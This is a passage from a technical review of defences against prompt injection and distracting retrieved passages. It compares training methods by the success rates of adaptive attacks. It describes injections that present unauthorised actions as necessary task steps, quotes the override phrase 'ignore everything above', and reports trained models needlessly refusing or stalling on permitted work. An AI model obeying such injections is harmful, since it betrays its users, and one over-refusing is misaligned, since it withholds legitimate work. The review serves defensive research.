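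Changing the loss then cut the remaining success rate by more than half. Chen and colleagues don't report how the new loss performs against these three attacks without the search, so its benefit with random injections is unknown. With searched injections in both cases, the new loss lowered the success rate of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which needs access to the model's weights, from 8.7% to 5.8%. But the success rate of a simpler attack that imitates the reserved markers rose from 9.7% to 10.6%.

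The fixed attacks alone would have misled a developer, because on them adding the search made the model look slightly worse. They also provide little information about how weaknesses are distributed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, SecPO's 1.4% attack success rate over six attempts would rise to 85% over 800, but the two long searches succeeded in only about 12% of cases. Most of the remaining weakness must therefore be concentrated in a small share of cases, whereas Meta-SecAlign was vulnerable in nearly all of them.

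The experiment shows that training on injections found by search protects far better than training on random ones with modest variation, but it doesn't test exaggerated noise. Meta-SecAlign's training inserts one random request per example, using a fixed template. A supporter of wide random variation would want dozens of unrelated commands in every style, position and language, and might reasonably object that nobody has tried this against an adaptive attacker.

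### Using the same injections on another model

Chen and colleagues reused the injections they had found for the small Llama model to train Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. This needed no new search and took 7 hours on eight processors. The breeding search succeeded in 93.7% of cases after Meta-SecAlign, 60.9% after training on the reused injections with the old loss, and 13.3% after training on them with the new loss. Fixed attacks succeeded in 2.9%, 5.5% and 1.8% of cases, respectively, so they again gave a misleading ranking, with Meta-SecAlign ahead of training with the old loss.

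A test of a separate training method, SecOPD, better isolates the effect of the injections. Changing only the injections in its training set cut the breeding search's success rate from 86.7% to 34.4%.

Both results weaken the strictest argument for worst-case training, which is that a model must learn from its own current failures. These models learned from another model's failures and still became much harder to attack. I take this as modest support for noise-like training too, because a fixed collection of examples can evidently work if the examples are strong enough, although making the collection still required a search.

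The protection also extended to tasks unlike those in the training data, which contained short requests with attached text and no examples of agents using tools. On 80 tasks from the agent benchmark AgentDojo, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded 63 times against Qwen with Meta-SecAlign and 7 times with SecPO. On three tests with instructions hidden in pictures, attack success rates were between 77% and 100% with Meta-SecAlign and zero with SecPO, even with 1,600 attempts, although SecPO's training used only text.

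### The cost to ordinary work

Chen and colleagues found that SecPO did not make Llama or Qwen less accurate, whereas adversarial training usually makes image classifiers noticeably less accurate on clean images. Averaged over six tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, Llama scored 46.9% undefended and 47.5% with SecPO, while Qwen scored 88.9% and 89.1%.

One explanation is that resisting attacks interferes less with a language model's ordinary work than with an image classifier's. An image classifier has to ignore small changes to the same pixels it needs for recognition, but a language model that ignores commands in marked data can still use the facts there. In one test, the trained model read that a pair of shoes had a low rating and bought a better pair, as the user had asked. On the 60 tasks of AgentDyn, which often require such changes of plan, it completed 71.7%,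 the same share as the undefended model. With so few tasks, a loss of several points could have gone unnoticed.

### The attacks that still work

Chen and colleagues examined 147 successful attacks on their trained Qwen model. Many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, the user asked an agent to repair a software environment, and a project file contained a claim that an extra piece of code was also required. The agent did the repair and also wrote the extra code, which was insecure.

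Most of these attacks came from DTaP, a benchmark that pairs agent tasks in areas such as medicine and finance with strong but fixed injections. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the model still completed the user's task, so the user might have noticed nothing wrong. Attacks on DTaP succeeded 7.6% of the time overall, but 12.3% of the time when the injection was closely related to the task. Even after training on injections found by search, the model seems to rely partly on the shortcut of ignoring only commands that look irrelevant.

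The average cost of a successful attack on the AgentDojo tasks also rose, from $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign to $34.90 against SecPO. That would discourage someone sending injections to strangers in bulk, but not an attacker who expects to steal something valuable. Cheaper models reduce the cost. The team's latest version of the attack can make all 800 attempts on each of the 80 tasks for less than $200 in total, or about $2.50 per task.

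### Comparing it with commercial models

Chen and colleagues ran the same AgentDojo attack on two commercial models. It succeeded on 9 of the 80 tasks against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and on 72 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attack succeeded on 7 against the trained Qwen model, which did about as well as GPT-5.5, since a difference of two tasks means very little. GPT-5.5 reasoned before answering, but the team trained and tested Qwen with reasoning switched off. Both companies have since released newer models.

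The team's chart also includes results from other papers, which are harder to compare. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's attack success rate of 14.3% comes from banking tasks, which are not among the 80 tasks, and combines attacks by human testers with automated ones. On DTaP, the attack success rate was 20.8% for GPT-5.5, which ran in different agent software, and 2.2% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 resisted more attacks than the trained Qwen model but completed fewer of the users' tasks under attack (58.2%, compared with 74.5% for Qwen).

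These figures support the claim that a fairly small open model can be as secure as some much larger commercial ones, but they aren't enough to rank the models precisely.

### Harder injections without a search

Gong and colleagues looked for a less compute-intensive way to make training injections harder. In Meta-SecAlign's data, obeying the injection usually produces an answer unrelated to the question. If the user asks which album has "Time" on it, the injection might be a multiplication problem whose answer is 98. A model can learn to reject "98" without learning to reject a wrong but plausible answer, such as the album *Wish You Were Here*.

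Their method, LocalAlign, starts with Meta-SecAlign's training. The model then writes, in a single step, a new instruction about the same data with a similar but wrong answer, such as a request to name a different album by the band. Training gives more weight to examples in which the wrong answer is a closer competitor. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on questions that need several passages (HotpotQA), questions about scientific papers (Qasper) and tasks with software tools (InjecAgent).

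| Attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, HotpotQA | 74.0% | 44.0% | 8.0% |
| Fixed, Qasper | 83.0% | 45.0% | 7.0% |
| Fixed, InjecAgent | 81.1% | 13.5% | 0% |
| PISmith, average of HotpotQA and Qasper | 97.0% | 65.0% | 25.5% |

When Gong and colleagues left out the similar-answer injections but kept the rest of the method, the success rates of the three fixed attacks rose to 24%, 27% and 21.5%, so much of the improvement came from the content of the injections. Against the full method, the adaptive attack still succeeded 25.5% of the time, about three times as often as the fixed ones. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 7.0% for SecPO, because the tasks differ and Meta-SecAlign's own rate was lower here too.

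With LocalAlign, Llama's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 80.3% to 73.9%, and a small Qwen model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 56.7% to 49.4%. Most of both losses had already appeared with Meta-SecAlign. The paper still describes the model's usefulness as comparable to that of the undefended model.

LocalAlign also gave little protection against passages that contain false information but no command. These attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time against the undefended model and 52.6% after LocalAlign.

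### Matching the model's internal state

All these methods train a model on its answers. For models that reason at length, an answer can run to thousands of words, which makes the training expensive. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, train the network's internal state instead. Just before the model starts to reply, it reads about six tokens of standard markers that are the same with or without an injection. The training makes the numbers inside the network at those tokens match what they would have been without it:

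> loss = sum, over all layers and these tokens, of |state with injection − original state without it|²

The training data combined 500 simple injections with 500 ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. Shah and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each of five reasoning models and gave each attacker eight attempts per case. Against the undefended models, the attackers succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases.

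| Model | Fixed attacks, undefended | Fixed attacks, trained | Adaptive attack at 8, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 0.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% | 0.7% | 59.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9% | 2.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% | 39.3% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% | 34.2% | 49.5% |

The first three models looked almost immune to the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker broke them in most cases. The Gemma model had almost no protection. One would expect this pattern from training on a small set of injections that were not found by search.

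The GPT-OSS row shows that an adaptive test can be too weak. The trained attacker succeeded slightly less often with eight attempts per case than the average fixed attack did with one. A better attacker would presumably have succeeded more often, so 37.0% is probably an underestimate.

Shah and colleagues also compared their method with training on the same data to reproduce the model's clean answer, including its reasoning. On GPT-OSS, this alternative did better against fixed attacks, at 27.6%, but worse against the adaptive one, at 57.4%. Fixed tests can therefore mislead a developer choosing between training methods, as well as between sets of injections. Matching internal states also made models less useful on some tasks. GPT-OSS's accuracy on a set of simple classification tasks fell from 88.8% to 72.1%. The tests covered only single replies, so how the method would work in an agent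 is unknown.

### A defence tested only on fixed attacks

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix a side effect of this training, which can make an agent fail to act on legitimate guidance in tool outputs. Such guidance is common, for example a message saying that a password change needs a code from the user's inbox. In one task with this message, the undefended model retrieved the code and changed the password. After training against injections, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to finish the job alone. The training had repeatedly penalised it for acting on text from tools and had rarely rewarded it for doing so.

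In RAISED, the model writes its own practice tasks, many of which require it to act on such guidance. It solves them, then writes injections for some of the tool outputs without seeing the user's request. A frozen copy of the model reads the clean record of each task and assigns a probability to every next token. The copy in training reads the record with or without the injections and learns to match those probabilities. This trains the model to keep its own normal behaviour, and the useful guidance stays in the text.

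On AgentDojo, RAISED cut the success rate of fixed attacks on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. Dhouib and colleagues also tried PISmith, but in most of their tests it never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. They rightly don't count this as evidence of robustness, and they limit their claims to fixed attacks. In the previous experiment, attack success against Meta-SecAlign and the Gemma model rose from about 2% to more than 80% once the attacker adapted, so RAISED's 1.0% is very little evidence that it would resist such an attacker.

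The results on usefulness are more informative. Without any attack, the undefended Gemma model completed 61.7% of AgentDyn's tasks. Meta-SecAlign's training lowered this to 45.6%, while RAISED lowered it only to 60.0%. The effect depends on the model. Dhouib and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both applied Meta-SecAlign's training to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and neither group saw a drop on AgentDyn.

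Longer training can do much more damage to a model's abilities. Doubling the length of Meta-SecAlign's training for Nvidia's Nemotron model lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 4.0% to 0.7%, but it also lowered the model's score on a set of short programming problems from 64.6% to 13.4%.

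## Does learning to ignore text weaken grounding?

Training a model to disregard text could weaken its grounding, meaning its tendency to base answers on the supplied evidence and not on memory or unrelated text. A model that ignored everything in its context would be immune to distractors and injected commands, but useless for retrieval-augmented generation, which depends on grounding. An ordinary accuracy score might not reveal a shift towards that extreme.

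### Two errors behind one score

A model that reads retrieved text can follow a misleading passage, for example by answering *Wish You Were Here* because that title appears in the passage. It can also ignore a correct passage and give a wrong answer from memory. The invented counts below compare a model's answers to 1,000 questions before and after distractor training. For 500 of the questions, the context contains the right answer. For the other 500, the context contains only misleading passages, but the model can answer correctly from memory.

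| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good text used | 450 | 390 |
| Good text ignored | 50 | 110 |
| Bad text resisted | 350 | 410 |
| Bad text followed | 150 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy doesn't change here, because the model gains 60 right answers in one group and loses 60 in the other, but it would change with a different mix of questions. If retrieval found the right passage for 80% of questions, the same training would lower accuracy from 86% to 79%. If it found the right passage for 20%, accuracy would rise from 74% to 81%. *The RAT* (2026) therefore separately measures how often retrieval succeeds, how often the model declines to answer in each case, and how often its answers are right.

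Some measures of robustness reward models for ignoring retrieved documents. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 retrieved documents. They checked whether a model did at least as well with documents as without, whether more documents ever made it worse, and whether the order of the documents mattered. Every model scored above 80% on all three measures, but a model that ignored the documents entirely would score 100%. Adding the model's own draft answer, written without retrieval, to the prompt raised robustness but reduced the gain from retrieval.

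A recent result that seems to strongly support distractor training has the same problem. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, irrelevant documents lowered the model's score by 30–40% compared with no documents, and training on questions with irrelevant context cut the drop to 10%. None of the test documents contained the answer, so a model that ignored documents altogether would have shown no drop.

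### RAFT

Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, combined distractor training with an incentive to use the evidence. They wanted to prepare a model for questions about one known collection of documents, such as a company's files, and compared this to studying for an open-book exam. They built the training set as follows:

1. Take a question and the passage that answers it, and add distractor passages, usually four.
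2. Keep the right passage in a chosen share of the examples, P. In the rest, leave only distractors.
3. Have GPT-4 write an answer that reasons step by step and quotes the right passage word for word.
4. Fine-tune the model to produce that answer.

The table compares Llama 2 7B trained with RAFT to the same model fine-tuned on questions and answers alone. HotpotQA questions require information from several passages, and the other two tests require the right command from a software library's documentation.

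| Training | Documents in the test? | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | TensorFlow Hub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and answers | No | 6.4% | 61.1% | 86.6% |
| Questions and answers | Yes | 4.4% | 42.6% | 60.3% |
| RAFT | Yes | 35.3% | 74.0% | 86.9% |

Documents made the ordinarily trained model worse on all three tests, and RAFT removed the damage. But on TensorFlow Hub, RAFT with documents scored barely higher than the ordinarily trained model without them, so the documents may have added very little there. Without the reasoning and quotations, RAFT's score fell to 25.6% on HotpotQA and 59.1% on Hugging Face, though it rose slightly on another software test.

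The best value of P was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the set of questions. Leaving out the right passage therefore helped on some sets but not all. The test contexts in this comparison always contained the right passage and four distractors, so the results don't show how the model behaves when the passage is missing.

More distractors weren't always better either. Zhang, Patil and colleagues varied the number of distractors in training and tested with the top three search results. The best number was three for one set of questions, two for another and one for HotpotQA, all below the four that the team normally used. Training with no distractors often gave worse results. These findings support including some distractors, but not exaggerating their number.

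RAFT could also weaken grounding outside a fixed collection. When the right passage is missing from a training example, the answer stays the same, so the model can produce it only from memory. This is useful if users will ask about the same documents, but it also rewards the model for answering without evidence. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) leaves the right passage out of 30% of examples, but has the model that writes the training answers state when the documents aren't enough to answer the question.

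### Both errors after distractor training

*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors in models that other teams, including Fang's and Yoran's, had trained to cope with poor retrieval. The researchers gave each model 3,000 questions, each with three Wikipedia passages, and sorted the questions by whether the original model could answer from memory and whether the passages contained the answer.

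The first two columns of results below cover questions that could be answered only from the passages and only from the model's memory, respectively. The third shows how often the model declined to answer when neither contained the answer. "Abstention" means further training by Sun and colleagues.

| Model | Right, using the passages | Right, despite useless passages | Declined when nothing could help |
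| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.9% | 85.8% | 0% |
| With Fang's training | 61.7% | 76.3% | 0% |
| With Fang's training and abstention | 52.8% | 68.9% | 65.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.7% | 82.1% | 0% |
| With Yoran's training | 44.5% | 90.0% | 0% |
| With Yoran's training and abstention | 45.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.0% | 76.0% | 0% |
| ChatQA, based on Llama 3 8B | 46.8% | 54.5% | 10.2% |
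| ChatQA with abstention | 48.9% | 62.8% | 67.9% |

After training for poor retrieval, all three models used good passages more successfully than the original models did. Two of the three became worse at answering from memory when the passages were useless, which is the error that this training should reduce. Both changes are exaggerated because the questions were sorted by what the original models could answer from memory. The first column contains only questions those models had failed without passages, and the second contains only questions they had answered correctly. Even so, the results give no sign that this kind of distractor training weakens grounding.

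### When no passage holds the answer

For roughly three in ten of these questions, neither the passages nor the original model's memory could supply the answer. A careful model would say that it didn't know, but the models trained by Fang and Yoran never did. Sun and colleagues blame distractor training. However, the original models never abstained either, so the training failed to fix the problem rather than causing it.

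Their own method uses 10,000 preference pairs. The preferred response is the right answer, or an admission of ignorance when neither source has the answer. The trained models declined 57% to 68% of the unanswerable questions. But nearly four in ten of their refusals were on questions they could have answered, and the model with Fang's training lost most of its earlier improvement in using good passages. When the team left the unanswerable questions out of training, that model again never abstained, and its use of good passages rose to 64.0%.

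Newer models also tend to answer when they lack sufficient evidence. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built pairs of contexts that differ only in whether they contain the key information. They told 39 models to answer from the context alone and to say "I don't know" if it wasn't enough. In 35 of them, unsupported answers were clearly more common than needless refusals. Qwen3.6-27B answered without sufficient evidence 27.9% of the time and refused despite sufficient evidence 6.4% of the time. With reasoning switched on, the figures were 56.6% and 2.1%. Reasoning increased unsupported answers in ten of the twelve Qwen models tested both ways.

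The team then tried to train the problem away with reinforcement learning. In one version, every answerable example came from a set of multi-step questions and every unanswerable example from a set of single-step ones. A second version reversed this, and a third included both contexts for each question. These are the error rates for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Multi-step: answered without evidence | Multi-step: refused despite evidence | Single-step: answered without evidence | Single-step: refused despite evidence |
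| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Only multi-step answerable | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Only single-step answerable | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both contexts for each question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

In the two mismatched versions, the model learned to recognise the type of question, and its response hardly depended on whether the evidence was there. Jakobi had warned of this danger in robot simulations. A developer who adds noise only to certain types of question could accidentally train a model to discount the context for those types.

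Pairing the contexts greatly reduced this model's unsupported answers but caused a few more needless refusals. With two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, it reduced both kinds of error on the multi-step questions, so reducing one doesn't always increase the other. However, including more answerable examples still led to more unsupported answers, and including more unanswerable ones led to more needless refusals.

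Tests of abstention have weaknesses of their own. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question makes nothing up and so gets a perfect score for faithfulness. Refusals can also contain false statements. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), models without retrieval responded to 32.4% of unanswerable questions by denying the question's premise rather than admitting they didn't know. The labels can be wrong too. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) mentions a question labeled unanswerable for which 27 systems had found relevant passages.

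### A false passage that fits the question

Distractor training mostly teaches a model to judge whether a passage helps to answer the question. A fluent passage on the right subject seems very helpful even when its answer is false. Ni and colleagues describe the external database as a new target for attackers. An attacker who can add a page with a false answer to it may not need to write any commands, and Gong and colleagues' injection training hardly helped against such pages.

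Search software doesn't solve this, because it scores how well a passage matches the question, not whether it is true. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) mixed altered passages with real search results and had a program sort them by relevance. In the two comparisons that included the true passage, its average position among 24 passages was 3.7 and 6.4. Passages that contradicted it ranked higher, at 2.2 and 3.6, and passages that negated it ranked higher still, at 1.8 and 2.7. A page saying that "Time" is not on *The Dark Side of the Moon* contains nearly all the same words as the true page, so a search program is likely to rank it highly.

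Telling the model to stick to its context can make its answers worse. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested a strict instruction to answer only from passages that apply to the question, without correcting them from outside knowledge. If the only such passage is false, a model that follows the instruction will give an answer that is fully grounded but wrong.

A model could instead check the text against its memory, and models already do this to some extent. Zhang, Peng and colleagues' benchmark included passages altered to contradict well-known facts, where the answer in the passage counted as correct. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, gave the expected answer to 85.5% of questions with the original passages but only 42.1% with the altered ones. Ignoring the altered passages counts as an error in this benchmark, but it would count as resistance if an attacker had altered them. Memory is a poor check when the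 facts have changed since training, which is one of the main reasons for using retrieval, and it is no help with subjects the model knows nothing about.

Random variation can't teach a model to detect a false passage if nothing in the text distinguishes it from a true one. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested nearly this case. It replaced the answer in true passages with a plausible false one and added four related passages that didn't answer the question. Prompting small models to abstain failed. No other passage contradicted the false one, so the models could have detected the error only from their own knowledge.

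Checking the source adds information the passage lacks. A system could give more weight to a record label's catalogue than to an anonymous fan page, or show users where a claim came from so they can check it. This helps only if the stated source is hard to forge, and even reliable publishers make mistakes.

Agreement between passages is useful when the passages are independent. RobustRAG answers from each passage separately, which limits the effect of a single false one. But ten pages that copied the same error look like ten independent sources, and an attacker who can plant one page can often plant several.

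Abstaining is the safest response when the passages disagree and the system has no other way to choose between them. When the context contained a true and a false passage, the strict instruction in *MisleadQA* raised abstention from 1.7% to 44.5%, so models still answered more than half the time. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the context contained only the true passage. If a system abstains when passages conflict, an attacker may be able to stop it from answering just by planting a contradiction.

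### Random passages that seemed to help

If a model handles some passages badly, a developer can also change which passages it receives. *The Power of Noise* made the odd suggestion of adding random passages on purpose. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 7B when the right passage came after the others, just before the question.

| Added passages | Random | Related, but without the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
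| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 48.6% | 42.8% |
| 4 | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| 14 | 58.6% | 41.2% |

Related passages lowered accuracy substantially, while fourteen random ones raised it slightly. Another model, MPT, improved from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages. The benefit depended on where the right passage appeared. When it came first, fourteen random passages cut Llama 2's accuracy to 35.3%. Adding random text to ordinary search results raised accuracy by up to 35% in relative terms, and even strings of random words helped. The paper suggests that extra text may keep the model's attention from narrowing too much. Entropy, a measure of how widely attention is spread, rose about threefold with random passages, but the paper doesn't treat this as conclusive.

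*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans et al., 2026) reproduced these results and found a simpler explanation. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens, offered a code for "no answer", and lacked the formatting that chat models expect. The software also cut off every answer after 15 tokens. With this setup, Llama 3 scored 14.6% with the right passage alone and 68.7% with twelve random passages added. With the right passage alone, most of its outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by part of the instruction, and adding random passages made this malfunction less common.

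The team then used the normal chat format, removed the length instruction and the code, and allowed 100 tokens. Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the right passage alone and 85.1% with fourteen random passages added. Across five models, adding the random passages lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a different prompt wording, one model still improved by about 2 points, but three got slightly worse and Llama 2 lost 5 points.

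If fourteen random passages hardly affect a model, exaggerating the noise to thirty during training gives it few mistakes to learn from, at least on simple factual questions. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) takes a more promising approach. It measures how strongly each passage misleads a particular model, collects strong distractors from several sources, and uses them to build a training set. Different passages mislead different models, so this is partly a search for the model's weaknesses.

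### Fetching fewer distracting passages

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, leave the language model unchanged and train the search step to avoid distracting it. Their method, LDAR, works like this:

1. Ordinary search software scores how similar each passage is to the question.
2. A small network reads the list of scores, but not the passages, and chooses a lower and an upper limit.
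3. The language model receives every passage whose rank falls between those limits and answers the question.
4. If the answer is right, training makes the network more likely to choose similar limits for similar lists of scores.

When a few passages score much higher than the rest, the network usually selects a narrow range of top-ranked passages. When all scores are low, it selects a wider range and sometimes leaves out the highest-ranked passages. The table gives results for documents of about 128,000 tokens, averaged over five open models and four commercial ones. In the refusal test, the document never contains the answer.

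| Text supplied | Finding a fact, open models | Finding a fact, commercial models | Refusing, open models | Refusing, commercial models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole document | 56.2% | 88.0% | 49.5% | 58.4% |
| Five top passages | 71.6% | 75.2% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Passages chosen by LDAR | 77.3% | 90.5% | 64.3% | 65.9% |

LDAR was the best of the three at finding facts, while supplying only 21% of the text to the open models and 50% to the commercial ones. It was worse than the simple five-passage method at producing refusals, probably because a larger selection is more likely to include something that looks like an answer. It also has no obvious protection against a planted falsehood, because its network receives only similarity scores, and a false passage written to match the question will score high.

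Shim and colleagues also trained LDAR on the refusal test itself. The network quickly learned to fetch almost no passages, so the language model could only refuse.

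## Do larger models still need this training?

Commercial models gained little from LDAR because they already handled long documents well. Some researchers expect elaborate distractor training to become unnecessary too, as models become capable enough to filter out noise on their own. Their best evidence comes from ordinary search results, which contain many irrelevant facts but few instructions.

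### Simple and elaborate training

In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an older and a newer model from each of two families, all with seven or eight billion parameters. They used four sets of general-knowledge questions and gave the models the top five search results in every test.

Most of their training methods differ only in which document accompanies each training question. Two methods change the loss instead. One is Fang's, which trains mainly on the hardest context. The other, invariant risk minimisation, penalises a model for doing better with some kinds of context than with others:

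> loss = sum of the losses for each kind of context + β × variance of those losses

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the percentage of test questions that each model answered exactly right, averaged over the four sets.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.2 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| Document with the answer, if found | 39.3 | 46.0 | 38.7 | 40.8 |
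| Top search result | 41.7 | 49.2 | 39.3 | 41.2 |
| Random search result for the same question | 41.1 | 48.3 | 39.4 | 40.7 |
| Search result for another question | 39.8 | 45.9 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| Yoran's mixture | 40.7 | 47.8 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| Fang's method | 40.6 | 44.3 | – | – |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 46.7 | 46.9 | 37.7 | 40.6 |

The choice of method mattered less for the newer models. The gap between the best and worst methods in the table shrank from 7.4 to 4.8 points for Llama and from 2.3 to 1.6 for Qwen. Invariant risk minimisation was well ahead on Llama 2, but on Llama 3 it did worse than using the top search result. Part of its lead on Llama 2 came from a set with only 278 test questions, where it beat every other method by more than 11 points.

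In three of the four models, random search results surprisingly beat documents chosen for containing the answer, and in the fourth the two tied. But the random results came from a search for the same question and were often on the right subject, so they were not exaggerated noise. Results from a search for another question are closer to exaggerated noise, and they did 1.0 to 2.4 points worse in every model.

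Ding and colleagues also trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two of the question sets. For the smallest model, training on documents with the answer beat training on random ones by an average of 2 points. Random documents were better by 1.6 points at 7 billion parameters, but by only 0.6 points in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they were 0.9 points worse in Llama 3 70B.

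These results are good evidence that elaborate methods add little for stronger models, but weaker evidence that those models need no training. Even Llama 3 gained 11 points from training on unrelated documents, probably in part because it learned to give short answers that matched the expected wording. The tests also always included search results, so they don't measure how much the noise reduced each model's accuracy.

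The proposed explanation has a similar weakness. Ding and colleagues think newer models are naturally better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. On one question set, before this training, Llama 2 was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, while Llama 3 was 6.2 points more confident in its right ones. But Llama 3 still benefited from training on random search results, which doubled its margin to 12.8 points.

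### Larger models have more to lose

Cao and colleagues compared a wider range of models, from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Larger models generally answered more questions correctly, but they weren't consistently more robust. For instance, Llama 8B was more robust than Llama 70B.

This is partly a result of how the researchers measured robustness. One of their measures is the share of questions on which documents leave a model no worse off, and a model can only do worse on questions it could already answer. Suppose one model can answer 70% of the questions and another 30%, and documents make each model get a tenth of those wrong. The first scores 93% and the second 97%, although both are equally easy to distract.

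The lost answers still reduce accuracy. Without documents, Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters, answered more questions correctly than OpenAI's o3-mini. With documents, it did worse than o3-mini and worse than it had done by itself. In about 14% of cases, it failed to keep a correct answer it had given without documents. If it had kept all those answers, its accuracy would have been about 12 points higher.

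Harder distractors can also make large models perform much worse, as hard negatives did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But among the models Lee and colleagues trained to handle such text, the largest improved least, as one would expect if Ding and colleagues are right.

### Harmless text that looks like an instruction

Larger models can be more easily distracted by stray instructions. Su and colleagues tested this with the DistractionIF benchmark, in which a model must do one task, such as translating a text or extracting names from it. The text contains three stray remarks that resemble instructions, for example to write a poem or leave out all punctuation. Gemini 3 Pro worked these remarks into emails, drafts and meeting notes so that they looked natural. A few resemble real attacks, such as a request to ignore everything above, but none were selected for their success in distracting models.

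GPT-4o then checked whether the model had done the task, ignored each of the three remarks and kept the right format. An answer passed only if it met all five criteria, so a model that met each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass just 59% of the tests.

With reasoning switched off, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) passed 66.0% of the tests, and the largest (235 billion) passed 37.6%. Scores fell as model size increased, whether the task came in the same message as the text, in a later message or in the system prompt.

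Turning on reasoning made the conventional Qwen3 models worse, at sizes up to about 32 billion parameters, but helped three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Because the largest Qwen3 models are all mixture-of-experts models, the experiment can't separate the effect of design from the effect of size. Leading commercial models generally did better than the others, though none was fully robust. The decline within one family therefore doesn't mean every large model will do badly.

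### Why size might hurt

Su and colleagues think larger models over-interpret the text. A small model may translate an editor's note along with everything else, while a larger one may recognise it as a request and act on it.

To test this idea, the team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had four equally likely choices. They compared good answers written by Gemini with bad answers in which the largest Qwen3 model had failed every criterion:

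> robustness margin = perplexity of the bad answers ÷ perplexity of the good answers

The margin fell from 2.24 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the 32-billion-parameter one, so larger models gave the bad answers a higher probability per token relative to the good ones. This fits the team's explanation but doesn't establish it. A Qwen model wrote the bad answers, and the larger Qwen models may simply be better at predicting its style. Even a margin of 1.30 is large, because it compounds with every token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, it would make the good one about 250 billion times as likely as the bad one.

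Training helped more than one would expect from the margin. The team generated 2,000 examples, each with the task and text in the same message. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each criterion it met.

| Position of the task | Passed before training | Passed after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same message as the text | 54.0% | 66.0% |
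| Later message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| System prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |

The model's scores on two general tests of following instructions rose slightly, so it hadn't become resistant by ignoring all instructions. The margin rose only from 1.45 to 1.51. The protection carried over when the task appeared in new positions, but the training and test examples used the same collection of stray remarks, so it's unclear whether it would carry over to new remarks.

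These findings are compatible with those of Ding and colleagues. A model that reads better can more easily recognise that an article on sheep farming doesn't help answer a question. It can also more easily recognise an instruction, but whether it should follow the instruction depends on who wrote it. Developers train models to follow instructions, which can encourage the wrong response unless the training also teaches models which parts of the context to take instructions from. A developer with a large model would therefore probably gain more from examples with stray instructions than from thirty extra irrelevant articles.

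### Attacks found by search

The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI studied how model size affects resistance to attacks in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024). The researchers trained models of different sizes to classify text, for instance as spam or not spam. They then added ten tokens to the end of each text to make the models misclassify it. They used two attacks: one drew the tokens at random until it succeeded or ran out of attempts, and the other was Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

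*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to models with up to 14 billion parameters. Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the gradient attack fooled the smallest model almost every time, but it fooled a model with about 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about a fiftieth of its size.

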